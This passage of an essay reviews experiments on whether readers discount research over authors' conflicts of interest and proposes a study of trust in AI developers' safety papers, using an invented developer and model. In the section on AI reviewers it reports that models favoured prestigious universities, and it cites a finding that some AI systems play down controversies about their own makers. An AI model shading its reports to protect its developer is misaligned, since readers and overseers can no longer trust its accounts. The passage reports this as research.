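This result counts against the premise that readers who know of a tie adjust for it, though some explanations are consistent with it. Reviewers may have found most of the declared ties trivial, or skimmed the email. They were also judging whether a paper deserved publication, and a reviewer can think it does while trusting its conclusion a little less.

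The trial showed that a journal can tell reviewers about conflicts without naming the authors. Machine-learning conferences that withhold competing interests until acceptance could do the same. Judging by the *Annals* scores, this would do little to lower reviewers' ratings.

### Doctors who read a funding line

Other trials asked practising doctors how credible they found a study. For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. In some versions, a drug company had funded the study and employed its second author as a consultant. The 395 psychiatrists who finished the survey rated the study's credibility, on average, at 4.64 out of 10 in those versions and 4.76 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

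The same psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply this general concern to the abstract they were reading. They were, however, more sceptical when the new drug beat the established one, rating the abstract 0.81 points lower.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners one abstract each, drawn from 75 real drug trials. Adding the funder's name raised confidence in the conclusion by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Adding both the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a large effect, and the data are compatible with a drop of 1.3 points in the second case.

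In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues showed 749 British doctors real *BMJ* articles on treating gout or indigestion, varying the statement about the authors' interests. The four versions of the statement made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in either article. Only about one in ten of the invited doctors volunteered.

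Two trials found clear effects. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 50 hospital clinicians a description of an invented antidepressant study. In one version, the lead professor earned about $100,000 a year from the manufacturer, and an uncredited medical writer had written the paper. Clinicians who read that version scored the study about 11 points lower on a 35-point credibility scale. The often-quoted 31% is this drop as a share of the scale. Relative to the other group's average score, the drop was nearer 40%.

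Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) ran the better-known trial. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 internists read abstracts about three made-up drugs, with methods of high, medium or low rigour. The doctors noticed the difference in rigour. When a drug company had funded a study, they also rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, as NEJM Clinician reports. They had the most confidence in studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

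A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012) notes that the discount applied even to large, well-designed trials. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. That is a fair ideal, but Cochrane's review found that sponsored trials favoured the sponsor more often even though they did about as well as other trials on most of the usual checks of method, so a doctor who stays a little wary of a well-designed company trial isn't necessarily making a mistake.

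### Why some doctors reacted and others didn't

| Trial | Material | How readers learned of the tie | What they rated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | Real manuscripts | Separate email | Desirability for publication | None |
| Schroter and colleagues | Real articles, shortened | Statement with the article | Confidence in conclusions | None found |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Real abstracts, names changed | Lines below the abstract | Confidence in conclusions | No large effect |
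| Tijdink and colleagues | Invented abstract | Author's consulting job and a line at the bottom | Credibility | None found |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Invented abstracts | Funding disclosure, in a study openly about funding | Rigour, confidence, willingness to prescribe | Lower |
| Lacasse and Leo | Invented description | Account of payments and ghostwriting, before the results | Truthfulness and honesty | Much lower |

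The prominence of the disclosure explains the pattern better than whether the study was real, since the Dutch abstract was as fictional as the ones that Kesselheim and colleagues wrote. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosures, so they had good reason to look for them and to give the respectable answer. Lacasse and Leo put the payments first, where a journal would put them last, and combined them with ghostwriting, which many people would call misconduct. In the four trials with little or no effect, the disclosure looked much like an ordinary one.

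The amount of other information probably matters too, since a journal reviewer can judge the whole manuscript, while a doctor reading one abstract has little else to go on. Similarly, the AI reviewers in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues often gave smaller penalties when they had to write a full review first.

Most of these trials tested funding or consulting, and employment may affect readers differently. Lacasse and Leo describe an earlier trial in which *BMJ* readers found an article on shingles less believable if its authors declared, in an ordinary competing-interests statement, that they worked for a drug company. In the French trial, most of the abstracts had authors who were company employees, and confidence was lowest in the version that disclosed this. That difference could be chance, but an author at an AI developer shouldn't assume that readers will treat her job as they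 treat a grant.

### Economists and the right to review

Control over a study may matter more to readers than money. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans read short descriptions of research findings and said how far they believed them. They then learned of a possible conflict and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%:

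| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| Author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

Increasing the payment a hundredfold lowered trust in the author by only another seven points. The company's right to review made a far bigger difference, and when the company gave up that right, readers found the paper more credible than they had before they knew anything about the data. This is directly relevant to developers' contracts with outside evaluators. If Brackwater wants people to believe a reassuring report on Heron, its right to remove findings may reduce the report's credibility more than its payment does.

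The ranking of the conflicts is more dependable than the exact percentages. Participants knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest and had to say how each one changed their minds, which made the conflicts very prominent. They also answered in words, which Barrios and colleagues converted to numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as 20% and "seriously" less as 50%.

Readers were also more lenient towards their own field. When a paper on a financial trading strategy came with a $1 million fee, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study industry. Safety researchers who work with developers may similarly see less harm in such ties than outsiders do.

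Barrios and colleagues argue that the 28% understates how much less readers value a conflicted paper, because readers already suspect some papers before they see any disclosure. In a simplified version of the calculation, a paper without conflicts is worth 100, a conflicted one is worth 61, and readers assume that 39% of papers are conflicted. They therefore value a paper of unknown status at 0.61 × 100 + 0.39 × 61, or about 85. When they learn that it is conflicted, its value falls from 85 to 61, a drop of 28%, but a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than one without conflicts.

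On these figures, authors with no ties also lose when readers can't tell who has ties, because readers value their papers at 85 instead of 100. A declaration of no conflicts should restore the lost value, but only if readers believe it. Just 2% of the economists thought their colleagues disclosed conflicts properly.

### When a famous employer helps

In computer science, a company's name can be an advantage as well as a liability. The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, gave each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) analysed the 500 papers. It used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure quality, then looked at how the other reviewers treated papers that were equally good by that measure.

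Reviewers who could see the names had 2.10 times the odds of recommending a paper if one of its authors worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 25% chance of a positive review, that would raise it to 41%. The figure was 1.58 for top universities and 1.63 for famous authors. The company effect was the largest of the three, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.4.

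Part of the advantage for company papers may reflect real quality. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough guide to how good a paper is. If company papers were better on average, reviewers who saw the names would have favoured them for qualities that the blinded scores partly missed. Reviewers who could see the names also bid more often to review papers from top companies. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, as the title page shows, and their study recommended hiding authors' names, which had apparently been helping their colleagues.

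ICLR provides weaker evidence in the same direction. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after ICLR switched to double-blind review in 2018, though other things may have changed at the same time. A famous individual can matter even more than a famous employer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when they saw only an unknown author's name, and 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's.

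These effects are compatible with the survey of economists, because a well-known employer suggests both competence and an interest in the result. WSDM reviewers judged technical work in general, and the analysis didn't separate papers that tested a company's own product. A reader of such a paper might admire the authors' skill but doubt their neutrality, and the two reactions could cancel out. An experiment could therefore find no overall effect of the byline "Brackwater" even if readers had taken it into account.

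### AI reviewers and prestigious universities

Experimenters can show an AI reviewer the same paper hundreds of times under different names, which is impossible with people. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, each attributed to one invented author from either a high-ranked or a low-ranked university. For accepted papers, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rated the version from the higher-ranked university higher in 15.3% of comparisons, lower in 6.2%, and the same in the rest. One review included the remark, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." All nine models tended to favour the higher-ranked universities.

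The bias was much more visible in probability-weighted averages like those from Jev. On that measure, the small model Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons, against 4.3% with the ratings it actually gave. A difference of 0.01 points could count as favouring a university, so the 68.6% shows that the preference was consistent but doesn't show that it was large.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten recent papers from *PNAS*. Papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, got lower quality scores than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford, in all three broad fields tested. The effect on recommendations to reject was small and mostly disappeared after correction for multiple tests. Even with the authors' names removed, the model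 identified who had written six of the ten papers until the team reworded the titles and abstracts.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) audited two models on 165 ICLR papers and found that affiliations barely changed their average scores. The first model gave averages of 7.43 with no affiliation, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. The second gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08, respectively.

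This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because the models hardly distinguished between papers. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, but both models, working from the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. When they reviewed in the ordinary way, they also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 7 can't show much favouritism, and a model with better judgement might show more.

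These audits tested models well behind current ones and compared universities, not companies, so they don't show how an AI reviewer treats a paper from Google or Anthropic, or one from the company that built the reviewer. The closest evidence on that is mildly encouraging. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found no significant partiality when models from seven companies judged other models' answers, although it reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers.

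### Side effects found in research on advice

Disclosure might also change how authors write. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't. They suggest that advisers who disclose may feel licensed to exaggerate because they have warned the other person, and may also exaggerate strategically because they expect that person to discount their advice. People did discount the advice, but by less than they should have.

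A public record of replications lists one for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up by the same team. Like the original, this 2019 replication by Sunita Sah found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, with little or no sign that disclosure changed what the people receiving the advice did. Some other experiments have found that disclosure made advice no more biased, or even less biased, so the effect on advisers probably depends on the setting.

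Authors have less room to exaggerate in a safety paper than in a private conversation, because other people can check the numbers and a company researcher knows from the start that her employer's name will appear. But an author who expects readers to discount a reassuring result might still write "Heron is honest" where "we found little deception" would be more accurate. Editors could look for this by comparing the abstract with the results.

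Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013, *The burden of disclosure*) found that disclosure could lower people's trust in an adviser's recommendation and still make them feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would go against the adviser's interests. This pressure seems unlikely to affect someone reading a paper alone, but it might affect a university partner who depends on Brackwater for access and whose contact there says openly that the company needs a good result.

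Disclosure can raise trust, as the 12% gain in the survey of economists shows. Readers in that survey learned that a company had given up some control, which reflected well on the study. The disclosures in experiments on advice are mostly bad news, so those experiments are a poor guide to how readers would respond to a statement like "Brackwater had no right to change this report".

### An experiment on AI developers

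No experiment appears to have kept an AI safety paper the same while varying the kind of organisation said to have written it. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, comes fairly close. It used invented descriptions of AI companies, but measured trust in the companies rather than in their research.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could write one short paper that measures how often Heron deceives users, and attribute it to four teams: Heron's developer, Brackwater; a rival developer, Ferrow; a university; and an outside evaluator that Brackwater pays. Half the readers would see a favourable result, with Heron deceiving users in 3% of cases, and half would see an unfavourable one, with 20%. Each reader would see only one of the eight versions.

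The four teams separate the two things that a company's name suggests:

| Who wrote the paper | Well-known AI company? | Gains if Heron looks safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater | Yes | Yes |
| Ferrow | Yes | Probably not |
| University | No | No |
| Evaluator paid by Brackwater | No | Yes, if it wants another contract |

Readers would say how likely it is that Heron's true rate is on the same side of 10% as the paper's figure. This measures belief in the result, which the *Annals* scores didn't. They would rate the methods separately. Different theories about readers predict different patterns, compared with the university's version:

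| If readers... | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| ignore affiliations | No change | No change |
| admire leading AI companies | More belief in Brackwater and Ferrow | The same |
| distrust anyone with a commercial interest | Less belief in Brackwater, Ferrow and the evaluator | The same |
| consider who gains | Less belief in Brackwater and the evaluator | Less belief in Ferrow, and as much or more in Brackwater |
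| suspect companies of advertising their models' power | No change | Less belief in Brackwater |

If developers mainly want their models to look safe, it is sensible for readers to consider who gains from a result. In the earlier invented example, a careful reader was 14 percentage points less confident in a favourable result if it came from Brackwater rather than an independent team, but 1 point more confident in an unfavourable result. If readers' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would need roughly 90 readers per version, or about 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that pattern. This is realistic, since the ICML survey of reviewers drew more than 1,100 replies. Detecting an adjustment half as large would take four times as many readers.

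The medical trials suggest that the affiliation should appear on the title page and the funding statement at the end, as they normally do, and that the invitation shouldn't mention conflicts of interest. Readers should also be asked, after giving their ratings, who they think wrote the paper. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish readers who dismissed the affiliation from those who never saw it.

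The evaluator's version needs the most thought, because developers control the terms of outside evaluation (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026) and the survey of economists suggests that readers care a great deal about such terms. Some readers should therefore be told that Brackwater could remove findings from the report, and others that it had given up that right. This would add two versions, but it would also show developers how much credibility they lose by controlling a report.

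A false byline would deceive readers, which the WSDM organisers refused to do in their experiment. Invented companies would avoid this problem, but they have no reputation to affect readers' judgements. With more work, four real organisations could run the same two tests, one that the model passes and one that it fails, and agree on a common text for each, so that every byline would be true. The tests would have to rely on public access to the model, because a claim about training data would look odd from a university.

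Machine-learning reviewers are the obvious participants for these experiments, which could also include other people who use safety papers. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *People don't trust scientific research when companies are involved*, report that industry funding damages a study's credibility with the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies' own assessments of AI, and even to direct testing by the government. It would be useful to test whether Americans still prefer these experts after learning that the developer pays them. A separate sample of officials and journalists would also help, since they often have to rely on papers they can't check.

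The experiment would show whether readers adjust for an affiliation, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. Judging that would require knowing how far developers' results differ from other people's. If Brackwater and Ferrow tested each other's models and found that a developer's own figure tends to be 3 percentage points too low, a reader who sees 3% from Brackwater and assumes 6% would be about right.
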